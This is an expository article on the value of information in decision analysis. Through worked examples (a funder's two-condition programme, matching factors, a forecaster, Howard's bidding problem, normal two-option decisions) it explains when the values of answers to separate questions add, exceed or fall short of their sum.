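# Valuing research on questions whose answers matter only in combination

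## What is an answer worth to someone who has to choose?

In decision analysis, the value of information is the expected payoff of choosing after learning something, minus the expected payoff of choosing now. A health service deciding whether to fund a drug can estimate how much another trial would improve the expected result of its decision, and compare that with the cost of the trial. According to *Value of Information* (Jackson, Presanis and colleagues, 2019), the decision theorists Raiffa and Schlaifer first set out the concepts in detail. Most of the later development has come from medical decision-making, though engineers have begun to use the concepts too.

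An answer's value depends on the choice it informs, so the same fact can be worth a great deal to one person and nothing to another. In a 1966 paper reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), Howard contrasts this with Claude Shannon's information theory, which uses only probabilities, whereas someone making a decision also needs to know what is at stake. On Shannon's measure, news of losing everything in the stock market and news of having whale steak for supper carry the same information if the two events were equally probable.

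If a funder values each open question this way, the separate values need not add up to the value of answering the questions together. Two answers can each be worth very little alone but a good deal as a pair, and a funder who ranks questions by their separate values will then put both near the bottom. This can happen with only one choice and two yes/no questions.

### A programme that needs two things to be true

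Suppose a funder can either run a programme or decline it. The programme costs 40 and pays 100 if conditions A and B both hold, otherwise nothing. Each condition has probability 0.5, and they are independent, so learning whether one holds doesn't change the probability of the other. Declining costs nothing and pays nothing. The funder is risk-neutral, which means it judges each option by its average payoff.

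Without research, the chance that both conditions hold is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The programme therefore brings in 25 on average and costs 40. Its expected payoff is −15, so the funder declines and gets 0.

Now let the funder learn, before choosing, whether A holds.

- If A holds, the programme succeeds whenever B does, which is half the time. Its expected payoff is 50 − 40 = 10, and the funder runs it.
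- If A fails, the programme cannot succeed. Running it would lose 40, so the funder declines and gets 0.

Each answer has probability 0.5, so the expected payoff of choosing after the answer is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Choosing now yields 0. The difference, 5, is the stand-alone value of A, which is the value to the funder of learning only A. B plays the same part in the programme as A, so its stand-alone value is also 5.

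If the funder can learn both conditions before choosing, there are four cases.

| A | B | Probability | Payoff of running | Best choice | Payoff of best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| holds | holds | 0.25 | 60 | run | 60 |
| holds | fails | 0.25 | −40 | decline | 0 |
| fails | holds | 0.25 | −40 | decline | 0 |
| fails | fails | 0.25 | −40 | decline | 0 |

The average of the last column is 0.25 × 60 = 15. Since choosing now yields 0, learning everything is worth 15.

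Real studies seldom settle a question outright. If a study of A is right 90% of the time, whether or not A holds, its result is positive half the time, and A then has probability 0.9. The chance that both conditions hold rises to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the programme is worth 45 − 40 = 5. After a negative result the chance is only 0.05, and the funder declines. The study is therefore worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, half as much as one that is always right.

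### The general measures

These calculations all have the same form. Rothery, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Value of Information Analytical Methods*, give the standard definitions for health economics. Write U(d) for the payoff of option d, which depends on a set of uncertain parameters, and E for an average over whatever remains uncertain. The expected value of partial perfect information, or EVPPI, is the value of learning one parameter X exactly:

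EVPPI(X) = E{ max over d of E( U(d) given X ) } − max over d of E( U(d) )

To calculate the EVPPI of X, we take the expected payoff of the best option given each possible answer, average these payoffs over the possible answers, and subtract the best expected payoff available now. X can also be a group of parameters. If the group contains every parameter in the problem, the result is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). If X is instead the data from a particular imperfect study, the result is the expected value of sample information (EVSI). For the funder's programme, the EVPPI of A is 5, the EVPI is 15, and the EVSI of the 90% study is 2.5.

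The inner averages are easy to calculate with two yes/no conditions but can be laborious in a model with dozens of parameters. The units of value depend on the chooser's attitude to risk. For a risk-neutral chooser, the values are amounts of money or health. For a risk-averse chooser, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* explains that analysts have used either the increase in expected utility or the most that person should pay for the answer, and that the increase in expected utility is a poor measure for comparing information across different decisions.

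### Why free information cannot hurt

None of the values above is negative, and none could be for a chooser who maximises expected utility. Informally, this is because anyone can ignore a free answer and do what they would have done anyway. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the argument back to a 1931 article by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

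The proof, as Skyrms presents it in *The Value of Knowledge*, depends on the order in which we add figures and pick the largest. For each possible answer and each option, the figure is the probability of the answer multiplied by the option's expected payoff given that answer. The figures for a perfect answer about A are as follows.

| Answer | Run | Decline | Larger figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A holds | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0 | 5 |
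| A fails | 0.5 × (−40) = −20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −15 | 0 | 5 |

Someone who chooses now must pick one column, and the better column totals 0. Someone who waits for the answer can pick the larger figure in each row, for a total of 5. With any number of answers and options, waiting never gives a lower total, because the largest figure in each row is at least as large as that row's figure in the best column. The two totals are equal only when one option is at least as good as every other after every possible answer.

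*Informational Substitutes (2017)* contains a shorter proof of the same theorem, which uses the fact that the best expected payoff is a convex function of the chooser's beliefs. A convex curve never bends downwards, so the average of two points on it never lies below the curve between them. Let p be the probability that A holds. The programme is worth 50p − 40, and the funder can always decline, so the best expected payoff is 0 until p reaches 0.8, then rises to 10 at p = 1. Evidence can move p up or down, but the average of its possible values stays at 0.5. A perfect answer moves p to 0 or 1, where the best payoffs are 0 and 10, so the average is 5. The 90% study moves p to 0.1 or 0.9, and the average is 2.5. A study that is right 80% of the time moves p only to 0.2 or 0.8. Both lie on the flat part of the curve, where the best payoff is 0, so the study is worth nothing even though it would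 change the funder's opinion of A a lot.

Skyrms spells out the theorem's conditions. Making the observation must not change what is being observed, as lighting a match to test whether it is dry would. The chooser must also expect to update correctly on the result and then pick the best option. Finally, the proof assumes a decision theory that keeps acts separate from states of the world. It fails in evidential decision theory, which treats an act as evidence about the state of the world. Under that theory, a person can have reason to refuse free information if it would lead them to an act that is itself evidence of a bad state.

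In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) add cases in which other people react when someone acquires information. They credit Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that such reactions can leave people worse off. None of this matters for a funder who quietly checks two facts about a programme, but it could matter if the inquiry tips off a competitor. The formula for EVPPI would then leave out part of the answer's effect.

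### Answers that cannot change the choice

Good's argument implies that an answer has no value if the same option is best whatever the answer is. A parameter can therefore matter a great deal to the outcome and still have no bearing on the decision. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) compares three systems that protect against an uncertain load, such as flood water against a levee. The systems cost 13, 15 and 17 million euros. Adding the expected damage from overloading brings the totals to 18.31, 15.84 and 17.12 million, so the 15-million system is the best choice at present.

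Learning the exact strength of the 17-million-euro system is worth nothing, because even if the system were indestructible, it would cost more than the 15.84 million expected from the current choice. Learning the factor that scales the damage under all three systems is worth only about 2,000 euros. That factor is uncertain by about a third of its mean, but the ranking of the systems almost never depends on it. Learning the strength of the cheapest system is worth 459,000 euros, because a favourable answer would make that system the one to buy.

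### A ceiling on what a study can be worth

Good's theorem also shows why a study of one parameter alone cannot be worth more than that parameter's EVPPI. If the funder already knows whether A holds, the result of a study of A adds nothing, because it bears on the payoff only through A. Knowing A is therefore worth exactly as much as knowing both A and the study result. Knowing both is worth at least as much as knowing the result alone, because extra free information cannot lower the expected payoff. So the study's EVSI cannot exceed 5, the EVPPI of A, however large or careful the study is.

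The precise condition, given by Jackson, Presanis and colleagues, is that the data must be independent of everything else in the model once the parameter is known. A pilot that tested the whole programme would not meet this condition. If the pilot revealed whether A and B both hold, it would be worth 15, because the funder needs to know only that to choose correctly in every case.

The ceiling gives a quick test before anyone designs a study. As Rothery and colleagues point out, research is not worth doing if the value of perfect information is below the cost of any study, while a value above the cost shows only that it might be. A study of A alone that costs 6 fails this test, because the ceiling is 5. One that costs 3 passes, but if it is 90% accurate it brings only 2.5, so the funder should still turn it down. For the final decision, Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide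 to value of information methods for prioritising research*, compare the EVSI with the study's cost and choose the sample size that leaves the largest difference. In health applications they first multiply a per-person value by the number of people the decision will affect, now and in future, which is itself uncertain.

### Chance that research cannot remove

Both conditions in the funder's programme are facts that somebody could find out before the choice. Uncertainty about such facts is reducible, or epistemic. Other uncertainty is irreducible, or aleatory, because no study beforehand can reveal how a future storm or a coin toss will turn out. An EVPI that covers both kinds includes the value of information that no study could provide.

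A small change to the programme shows the size of the error. If it paid 200 or nothing on the toss of a fair coin when A and B both hold, instead of a sure 100, the average payoff would be unchanged, so a risk-neutral funder should value research exactly as before. Someone who could also foresee the toss would run the programme only when A, B and the coin were all favourable, with probability 0.125, and would gain 160 each time, for an expected payoff of 20. Research can supply only 15 of that, because no study can predict the toss. Computing the EVPI from payoffs already averaged over chance avoids the error, because each option's payoff then depends only on things a study could reveal.

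The gap can be much wider in practice. In the example of the three protection systems, perfect knowledge of everything, including the highest load the system will ever face, would be worth 2.3 million euros. Straub and colleagues put the value of knowing only the reducible part at 0.92 million, and they recommend reporting that figure, which they call the value of a perfect model. A single variable can have both reducible and irreducible uncertainty. Nobody can know the highest future load in advance, but records of past loads can narrow down its distribution. Learning the uncertain parameter of that distribution exactly is worth 336,000 euros, and the value of the records rises towards that upper limit as more loads are recorded.

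### Five and five make fifteen

All the uncertainty in the funder's original programme is reducible, and it comes from two conditions. Learning either one alone is worth 5, but learning both is worth 15, which is 5 more than the sum of their separate values.

The size of such a gap depends on the payoffs, and here on the cost of the programme. It is small for the protection systems, where the separate values of the five reducible parameters add up to about 95% of the value of knowing all five. Straub and colleagues note that the value of a group can also be less than the sum of the separate values. It can be more than the sum even when the quantities are independent, as with two quantities in a bidding problem that Howard and Matheson point to.

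The gap can reverse a funder's decision. Suppose settling A and settling B cost 6 each. Each study is worth only 5 on its own, so a funder who evaluates them one at a time will reject both, even though together they cost 12 and are worth 15.

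## How can two answers be worth little apart and much together?

The joint value of a group of parameters is the value of learning them together. The interaction value of two parameters is their joint value minus both stand-alone values, which is 5 for A and B. The values are superadditive when the interaction value is positive and subadditive when it is negative.

The surplus of 5 depends on the programme's cost as well as on its need for both conditions. If the programme were cheap enough, the same two conditions would have subadditive values.

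### Conditions that must all hold

If the programme costs c instead of 40 and nothing else changes, running it without research has an expected payoff of 25 − c. This rises to 50 − c if the funder learns that A holds, and to 100 − c if the funder learns that both conditions hold. If either condition fails, the programme earns nothing, and a funder who knows this will not run it.

If c is above 50, running the programme would lose money on average even after good news about A or B alone, so the funder declines whatever that answer is. The stand-alone value of each question is therefore 0. A funder who learns both answers can still run the programme in the quarter of cases where both hold, so the joint value is 0.25(100 − c), or 10 when c is 60. At that cost, it would be worth paying up to 10 to settle both questions, even though no study of just one would be worth paying for, however accurate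 or cheap.

If c is between 25 and 50, good news about one condition is enough for the funder to go ahead. Each stand-alone value is 0.5(50 − c), and the joint value is still 0.25(100 − c). Subtracting both stand-alone values from the joint value gives an interaction value of 0.75c − 25, which is positive when c is above 33.3 and negative when it is below.

If c is below 25, the funder would run the programme without any research and expect to gain 25 − c, so we subtract this gain from the payoff with research. Each stand-alone value is then 0.5c, the joint value is 0.75c, and the interaction value is −0.25c.

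| Cost of programme | Choice without research | Stand-alone value of A or B | Joint value | Interaction value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | run | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| 30 | decline | 10 | 17.5 | −2.5 |
| 33.3 | decline | 8.3 | 16.7 | 0 |
| 40 | decline | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| 50 | decline | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 60 | decline | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 80 | decline | 0 | 5 | 5 |

When the programme costs 20, research can help only by stopping it if it would fail. Learning that A fails saves the funder 20, and this happens half the time, so knowing whether A holds is worth 10. The same is true of B. But a quarter of the time both conditions fail, and either answer alone would be enough to stop the programme. Adding the two separate values counts that saving twice, so the sum overstates their combined value by 0.25 × 20 = 5.

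At a cost of 30, the funder declines without research, but the values are subadditive. Each stand-alone value includes the gain of 70 when both conditions hold, so their sum counts this gain twice. Each also includes a loss of 30 when the funder goes ahead on good news about one condition and the other fails, which learning both answers would avoid. The extra count of the gain averages 0.25 × 70 = 17.5 and the avoided losses average 0.5 × 30 = 15, so learning both is worth 2.5 less than the sum of the stand-alone values.

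So even when both conditions must hold, whether the answers are complementary depends on what the funder would do without research and how far a single answer would go towards changing that choice. The surplus is largest at a cost of 50, where good news about one condition only just fails to justify running the programme.

### Factors that have to match

In other problems, neither factor is good or bad in itself, and a policy's value depends on how the two combine. Suppose a policy gains 10 if the two factors match and loses 10 if they differ. Each factor independently takes one of two forms with equal probability. Doing nothing gains 0.

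Without research, the chance of a match is one half and the policy's expected payoff is 0. Learning either factor alone has a stand-alone value of 0, because the other factor is still equally likely to match it or not. A funder who learns both can adopt the policy if they match and reject it otherwise. This gives a gain of 10 half the time, so the joint value is 5.

Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2010), in *When Are Signals Complements or Substitutes?*, describe an example from a 1993 paper by Dow and Gorton. A technology company's lead engineer may leave to found a competitor, and the engineer's current technology may succeed or fail. The company does well if the engineer stays and the technology succeeds. It also does well if the engineer leaves and the technology fails, because it is then likely to stay dominant in its market. It does worse in the other two cases, where it either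 faces a competitor with a promising technology or carries on with a dubious project. An investor who hears only that the engineer is leaving may not know whether to buy or sell.

An encrypted message and its code, another of their examples, can have the same structure. Suppose the message is "yes" or "no", and the code is equally likely to keep or reverse its meaning. Someone with only one of them learns nothing about what the sender meant, but someone with both knows exactly.

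Unlike the answers about the two conditions, these answers do not become substitutes when the stakes change. If the policy gained 12 from a match and lost 8 from a mismatch, the funder would adopt it without research, for an expected payoff of 2. One answer would still leave the chance of a match at one half, so it would be worth nothing. Learning both would let the funder avoid the loss of 8 half the time, for a joint value of 4.

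Each answer is worth exactly 0 alone only because the odds are even. Suppose the stakes stay the same, but each factor has a 60% chance of taking the same, more common form. Each answer is then worth 0.8 alone, and the two are worth 4.8 together. If the chance is 90%, each is still worth 0.8 alone, but the two together are worth only 1.8. The values are then only slightly superadditive, because the funder is already fairly sure that the factors match.

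### A forecast and the forecaster's competence

Sometimes one answer matters only because it affects how much weight to put on another. Börgers and colleagues give the example of a weather forecast and the forecaster's qualifications. The qualifications can be valuable only to someone who has the forecast.

Suppose an outdoor event gains 10 on a dry day and loses 20 on a wet one. The organiser can cancel it and get 0. Dry and wet days are equally likely. The forecast is equally likely to come from an expert, who is right 90% of the time, or from a novice, who guesses and is right half the time.

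- With no information, holding the event has an expected payoff of −5, so the organiser cancels.
- Learning only who made the forecast leaves the chance of a dry day at one half. The organiser still cancels, and the answer is worth 0.
- A forecast from an unknown forecaster is right 70% of the time. After a forecast of dry weather, the event is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. This happens half the time, so the forecast is worth 0.5.
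- With both answers, the organiser holds the event only when the expert forecasts dry weather. This happens a quarter of the time, and the event is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so the joint value is 1.75.

The last-in value of a parameter is what learning it adds when all the others in the group are known. Here the forecaster's identity has a stand-alone value of 0 and a last-in value of 1.25. If a wet day cost 30 instead of 20, the forecast would also be worth 0 on its own, because the organiser would cancel even after a forecast of dry weather. The two answers together would still be worth 1.5.

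### Complements in every decision

In these examples we have asked whether two answers are worth more together in one particular decision. Börgers and colleagues use a stricter definition. They call two signals, or pieces of evidence about some state of the world, complements if having one never lowers the value of the other in any decision whose payoff depends on that state, and substitutes if having one never raises that value in any such decision.

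In a single decision, this means comparing an answer's last-in value with its stand-alone value. When the programme costs 40, B is worth 5 alone and adds 10 once the funder knows A. When the programme costs 20, B is worth 10 alone but adds only 5 once the funder knows A. So A and B are neither complements nor substitutes under the stricter definition. Börgers and colleagues point out that many pairs are neither.

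They also describe the comparison as a choice between two coin tosses. In the first, heads reveals both A and B, and tails reveals nothing. In the second, heads reveals A and tails reveals B. The values are superadditive if the funder prefers the first, all-or-nothing toss. At a cost of 40, the all-or-nothing toss is worth 7.5 and the other 5. At a cost of 20, it is still worth 7.5, but the other is worth 10. Two signals are complements in the strict sense if the all-or-nothing toss is at least as good in every decision. This is an instance of the question David Blackwell studied in the 1950s, of when one source of information is at least as valuable as another whatever the decision.

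If one signal in a pair is uninformative alone, the pair always meets the definition, because that signal has a stand-alone value of 0 and free information cannot have a negative value. The matching factors at even odds and the forecaster's competence are examples.

Börgers and colleagues study pairs of signals that are each informative alone, in the case of two states and two possible findings per signal. They prove that the signals are complements only if they show what the paper calls meaning reversal, where two findings that would each make a state more likely if received alone do not make it more likely when received together. Meaning reversal is also sufficient here, provided the two findings that favor the state can occur together and so can the two that count against it. With more states it is not sufficient.

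In the engineer example, suppose the engineer stays with probability 0.6 and the technology succeeds with probability 0.6, independently. The company then has a 0.52 chance of doing well. Learning either that the engineer is leaving or that the technology will fail lowers that chance to 0.4, but if both are true, the company is certain to do well. The funder's two conditions don't produce this reversal, because the programme fails if either condition fails, and good news about both is better than good news about one.

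The forecaster example is fragile because it depends on the forecaster's competence being unrelated to the weather. Suppose instead that the expert is on duty on 55% of dry days and 45% of wet ones, that the novice is now right 70% of the time, and that the event gains or loses 10. Learning only that the expert is on duty raises the chance of a dry day to 0.55, which is enough to justify holding the event, so learning who is on duty is worth 0.5 alone. But an organiser who has the forecast will follow it whoever made it, so also learning the forecaster's identity adds nothing, and the values become subadditive. Börgers and colleagues show that the message and code do not have this weakness, because meaning reversal survives a small change that makes the code informative alone.

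A funder with one decision to make can use the interaction value for that decision. The stricter definition is more useful to someone who must commission research before knowing which decisions it will inform.

### Howard's bidding problem

The bidding problem in Howard's 1966 paper is an early published example of superadditive values. A company wants to maximize its expected profit when bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. It doesn't know its own cost of doing the work, p, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, l, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. The two are independent.

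With no further information, a bid of b wins with probability 1 − b/2 and, if it wins, earns b − 1/2 on average. The product is largest at b = 5/4, where it equals 3/8 × 3/4 = 27/96. Howard and Matheson also reprint a 1967 sequel that gives the results for all four cases.

| What the company knows | Best bid | Expected profit | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5/4 | 27/96 | |
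| Own cost, p | 1 + p/2 | 28/96 | 1/96 |
| Lowest rival bid, l | just under l if l is above 1/2, otherwise no bid | 54/96 | 27/96 |
| Both | just under l if l is above p, otherwise no bid | 56/96 | 29/96 |

The stand-alone values add up to 28/96, so the interaction value is 1/96. For the company, knowing its own cost is worth 1/96 if it knows nothing else and 2/96 if it already knows the rival bid.

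A company that knows only the rival bid makes two kinds of mistake. With probability 1/16, it wins a contract that costs more to carry out than it pays. It also stays out when the rival bid is below 1/2, even though its own cost might be lower still. Learning its cost as well prevents both mistakes, and preventing each is worth 1/96.

Howard's explanation in 1966 was that a company with both answers can never lose money, whereas a company with only one of them can. The 1967 paper, which works out the full distribution of profits, shows that this risk exists only for a company that knows just the rival bid. A company that knows just its own cost can't lose money because it always bids above that cost.

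The surplus is only about 3% of the joint value here. A company that valued the two answers separately would rightly pay to learn the rival bid first. Howard was struck more by the importance of the rival bid than by the surplus, and joked that he had shown the payoff from industrial espionage.

### When the answers are correlated

The parameters so far have mostly been independent. If they are correlated, learning one partly reveals the other. Suppose the funder's programme again costs 40, and A and B each hold with probability 0.5. Let s be the probability that B holds if A does, so the conditions are independent when s is 0.5.

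| s | Chance that both hold | Stand-alone value of A or B | Joint value | Interaction value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 10 | 18 | −2 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 20 | 24 | −16 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 20 | −20 |

The values become subadditive once s passes about 0.57, so even a mild positive correlation removes the surplus. Good news about A is then also good news about B, so it does much more to justify the programme. When s is 1, the two conditions always hold or fail together, so learning the second adds nothing. Börgers and colleagues compare this to hearing from two advisers who use the same sources and say the same thing. They show that perfectly correlated signals are substitutes in every decision.

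A slight negative correlation increases the surplus. When s is 0.4, learning that A holds makes B less likely, so the programme then only breaks even on average. Neither answer is worth anything alone, but the two together are worth 12. The joint value is lower than under independence because A and B hold together less often.

Correlation affects the matching factors differently. Suppose the chance of a match is 0.8. Learning one factor then reveals a good deal about the other, but the chance of a match is still 0.8 whichever form the first factor takes, so each answer alone is still worth 0. Their joint value falls from 5 to 2, because the funder would adopt the policy even without the answers and gains only by avoiding the 20% of cases in which it would lose 10. Even so, neither answer has become a substitute for the other.

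Two studies of the same question can also have correlated errors. Chopra (2025), in *A Note on Complementary and Choice of Information*, compares pairs of medical tests for one disease. Suppose each test is right two-thirds of the time, the patient is equally likely to have the disease or not, and treatment gains 10 if the patient has it and loses 30 otherwise. One positive result does not justify treatment, so either test alone is worth nothing. The value of a pair depends on how the two tests' errors are related.

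- If the tests always give the same result, the pair is also worth nothing.
- If their errors are independent, two positive results raise the chance of disease to 0.8. Treatment is then worth 2, and the pair is worth about 0.56.
- If the tests are never wrong together, two positive results prove that the patient has the disease, and the pair is worth about 1.67.

Chopra shows that this ranking holds in every decision, but defines complementarity differently from Börgers and colleagues. Chopra compares two people who are equally confident that the disease is present, one because of a first test and the other because of, say, family history. The tests are complements if, on average, the second test is worth more to the person who has had the first. If the tests' errors are independent, the second test is worth the same to both people, so Chopra would not attribute the gain of 0.56 to complementarity.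 For someone deciding whether to buy both tests, the gain is the same under either definition.

Chopra shows that positively correlated errors can make a pair more informative, though these tests might suggest that they always make it less so. Suppose two measurements of the same quantity have normally distributed errors with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The precision of the best combined estimate (1 divided by its variance) is 1.25 if the errors are independent. It falls to 1 if their correlation is 0.5, but rises to about 1.84 if it is 0.9. With a perfect correlation, the second error is twice the first, so doubling the first measurement and subtracting the second cancels the error and gives the true quantity.

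## When should the joint value be expected to exceed the sum?

The values of two answers add up exactly only in special cases. Samson, Wirth and Rickard (1989) point out in *The value of information from multiple sources of uncertainty in decision analysis* that in a large proportion of decision problems, the values of perfect information about separate uncertainties do not add up even approximately. They attribute this to the nonlinearities and discontinuities inherent in such problems. In the funder's case, the discontinuity is the switch from declining the programme to running it.

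### Separate decisions

The joint value equals the sum when the parameters are independent and belong to separate decisions. Suppose the funder is considering two programmes that each cost 40. The first pays 100 if A holds and the second pays 100 if B holds. A and B are independent, and each has probability 0.5. Each programme has an expected net payoff of 10, so without research the funder runs both. Learning A saves the cost of 40 half the time, so it is worth 20. Learning B is also worth 20, and learning both is worth 40.

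This works because the payoffs add and neither choice restricts the other. Whatever the funder knows, it can make the best choice about each programme separately. The value of any information is therefore its value for the first decision plus its value for the second. Since A and B are independent, learning A helps only with the first decision and learning B only with the second, so each is worth 20.

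De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, uses the same step to prove a more general result. Every possible source of information is at least as valuable in one decision problem as in another if and only if the first problem is equivalent to the second plus a separate decision, with the payoffs added. Adding more options to a single decision does not reliably make information more valuable.

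If the conditions are correlated, the values no longer add, even though the decisions are still separate. Suppose B has a probability of 0.8 if A holds and 0.2 if it fails. Learning whether A holds is still worth 20 for the first programme, but also worth 10 for the second, because the funder will drop the second programme if A fails. Each answer alone is worth 30, and the two together are still worth 40. When each payoff depends on only one parameter, correlation between the parameters can make the values subadditive but never superadditive. Each stand-alone value includes what that answer reveals about the other decision, which adds nothing for someone who has both answers. *The Value of Information in Portfolio Problems with Dependent Projects* (Bhattacharjya, Eidsvik and Mukerji, 2013) studies this situation for someone choosing a subset of projects with correlated, normally distributed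 profits.

A shared budget also links the decisions. Suppose the conditions are independent again, but the funder can afford only one of the two programmes. Without research, its expected payoff is 10. If it learns that A holds, it runs the first programme and gains 60. If it learns that A fails, it runs the second and expects 10. The average is 35, so learning A or B alone is worth 25. A funder with both answers gains 60 unless both conditions fail, so its average payoff is 45 and the joint value is 35. The stand-alone values add up to 50, more than the joint value, because the funder can use either answer to avoid a bad programme. When one programme has a much higher expected payoff than the other, the joint value can exceed the sum.

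### Two options and normally distributed payoffs

*The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem* (Bickel, 2008) lists several plausible rules about the value of information that turned out to be false. Information is not always more valuable when there are more options or more initial uncertainty. Decision analysts have made more progress with a simplified problem in which a risk-neutral person chooses between two options and the difference between their payoffs has a normal distribution. In 1959, Schlaifer published a formula for the value of information in this problem.

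Let D be the payoff of the first option minus the payoff of the second, and suppose that D = m + X + Y, where m is the average difference and X and Y are independent normal parameters with mean 0. Someone who learns X revises the expected difference from m to m + X. Before the answer arrives, this revised figure is normally distributed with mean m and the same standard deviation as X. Someone who learns both parameters revises the expected difference to m + X + Y, which has a standard deviation equal to the square root of the sum of the two variances. Let s be the standard deviation of the revised figure, which measures how much uncertainty the research resolves.

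Suppose the second option is ahead, so that m is negative. Research pays off only if the revised difference is above 0, in which case the chooser switches to the first option and gains that difference. The average gain is the integral of (sz − |m|)φ(z) over all z above |m|/s, where φ is the standard normal density. If we write u for |m|/s and Φ for the standard normal distribution function, the integral is:

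value = s[ φ(u) − u(1 − Φ(u)) ]

By symmetry, the same formula applies when the first option is ahead. The term 1 − Φ(u) is the probability that the research will reverse the choice.

The table below gives the values when X and Y each have a standard deviation of 1. Then s is 1 for one answer and √2 (about 1.41) for both.

| Average difference, m | Value of X or Y alone | Sum | Joint value | Interaction value |
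|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.56 | −0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.198 | 0.396 | 0.349 | −0.047 |
| 0.72 | 0.138 | 0.276 | 0.276 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.200 | 0.033 |
| 1.4 | 0.037 | 0.073 | 0.120 | 0.047 |
| 2 | 0.0085 | 0.017 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 0.0004 | 0.0008 | 0.0086 | 0.008 |

When m is 0, the chooser is indifferent between the options, so any answer is enough to decide between them. The joint value then can't exceed the sum, because someone who has learned X will often have picked the right option already, which leaves less for Y to improve. This holds for any independent parameters whose effects add, whether or not they are normally distributed. The value of an answer to an indifferent chooser is half the average size of the change it makes to the expected difference between the options, and the average size of X + Y can't be more than the average size of X plus the average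 size of Y.

As m grows, a single answer becomes less likely to reverse the choice. Two answers that point the same way can still reverse it, so the joint value falls more slowly than the stand-alone values and exceeds their sum once m passes about 0.72.

The ratio of the joint value to the sum keeps growing after that, but the surplus is largest when m is about 1.4 and then shrinks. When m is 3, the two answers together are worth 11 times the sum of their stand-alone values. If one unit is a million pounds, the joint value is about £8,600 and the sum is £760. When m is 5, the ratio is about 670, but the joint value is only £72. A funder who looked for the highest ratios would therefore find pairs of questions that are hardly worth asking.

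### How far ahead must one option be?

Keisler (2005), in *Additivity of Information Value in Two‐Act Linear Loss Decisions with Normal Priors*, derives exact and approximate conditions for the values of two independent risks to be superadditive in this problem. He also gives several applications in which other decisions reduce to the same form. This problem covers many cases. If two competing programmes have independent, normally distributed payoffs, for example, the difference between the payoffs is also normal. Subtracting a normal quantity affects the spread in the same way as adding one, so the formula applies unchanged.

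For a particular pair of parameters, we can compare the joint value with the sum by using the formula three times, once for each parameter and once for both. A quicker test uses the rate at which the value grows as research resolves more of the variance, which is φ(u)/(2s) per unit. This rate increases as long as s is below |m|. So if the average difference between the options is at least as large as the joint standard deviation, each additional unit of variance resolved is worth more than the one before, and the joint value must exceed the sum. This holds for any number of independent normal parameters, however unequal they are.

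Passing this test is sufficient for the joint value to exceed the sum, but not necessary. In the table, the joint standard deviation is 1.41, but the values become superadditive when m is about half of that. If the standard deviations are 1 and 0.25, they become superadditive when m is about 0.32. In that case, a parameter that looks negligible can be worth much more when studied with a larger one. When m is 1, learning the parameter with the smaller standard deviation is worth less than 0.000002 on its own, but 0.0076 to someone who already knows the other.

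In Bickel's main example, an oil company is deciding whether to drill a well whose net present value has a mean of $10 million and a standard deviation of $20 million. For a risk-neutral company, perfect information about the well would be worth $3.96 million. The company can buy a seismic survey for $2 million, and the survey's results have a correlation of 0.5 with the true value. Bickel shows that the survey is worth as much as perfect information about a quantity with half the standard deviation. By the formula, that is $0.83 million, which is less than half the value of perfect information about the well. It is also less than the survey's price, so the survey is not worth buying.

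Now suppose the well's value is the sum of four independent parts, each with a standard deviation of $10 million, and a separate study could determine each part. Each study is worth $0.83 million alone, for a total of $3.33 million, but all four together are worth $3.96 million. If each study costs $0.9 million, a company that evaluates them one at a time will buy none, even though the full set is worth more than the $3.6 million it costs.

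The company's attitude to risk changes these figures. Bickel assumes a risk tolerance of $100 million, which means the company would accept a sure $8 million in place of the well's uncertain payoff, which averages $10 million. Perfect information is then worth $4.90 million. The well's value to this company is closer to break-even than its average payoff is, and research can also help the company avoid a risk it dislikes.

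### When the rule about distance fails

These results depend on the parameters having additive effects. The programme that needs both A and B fails if either one fails, so the values stay subadditive however cheap the programme becomes. Even when it costs 5 and is ahead by 20, one bad answer reverses the choice.

The matching factors are an exception of the opposite kind. At even odds and equal stakes, the funder is exactly indifferent about the policy, yet the joint value exceeds the sum because learning only one factor doesn't change the policy's expected payoff.

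We have to compare the average difference between the options with how far a single answer can move it. If no answer to any one question would change the choice, but some combination of answers would, the stand-alone values are all 0 and the joint value is positive. This is true for any distributions and any way of combining the parameters.

### Estimating a quantity

Some decisions involve choosing a number rather than picking from a few options. For example, an engineer might have to choose a pumping station's capacity before knowing the demand. Let Q be the demand and a the capacity, and suppose the loss is (Q − a)². The best choice is then the mean of Q, and its expected loss is the variance of Q.

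If the engineer learns a parameter X, the best choice becomes the average of Q given X. This reduces the expected loss by the variance of that average, so the EVPPI of X is Var(E(Q given X)). Perfect information eliminates the loss, so the EVPI is Var(Q). Straub and colleagues note that dividing a parameter's EVPPI by the EVPI gives its first-order Sobol' index, a standard sensitivity analysis measure of the share of the output's variance that the parameter explains. The same calculation for a group of parameters gives the share that the group explains.

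With this kind of loss, the joint value of independent parameters is never less than the sum of their stand-alone values. To see why, suppose Q depends only on X and Y. Q is then the sum of four parts: its overall average, the change in that average from learning X, the change from learning Y, and a remainder that depends on X and Y in combination. If X and Y are independent, the last three parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of Q. The variances of the two changes are the stand-alone values of X and Y, so the interaction value is the variance of the remainder, which can't be negative. It is 0 only when the effects of X and Y add.

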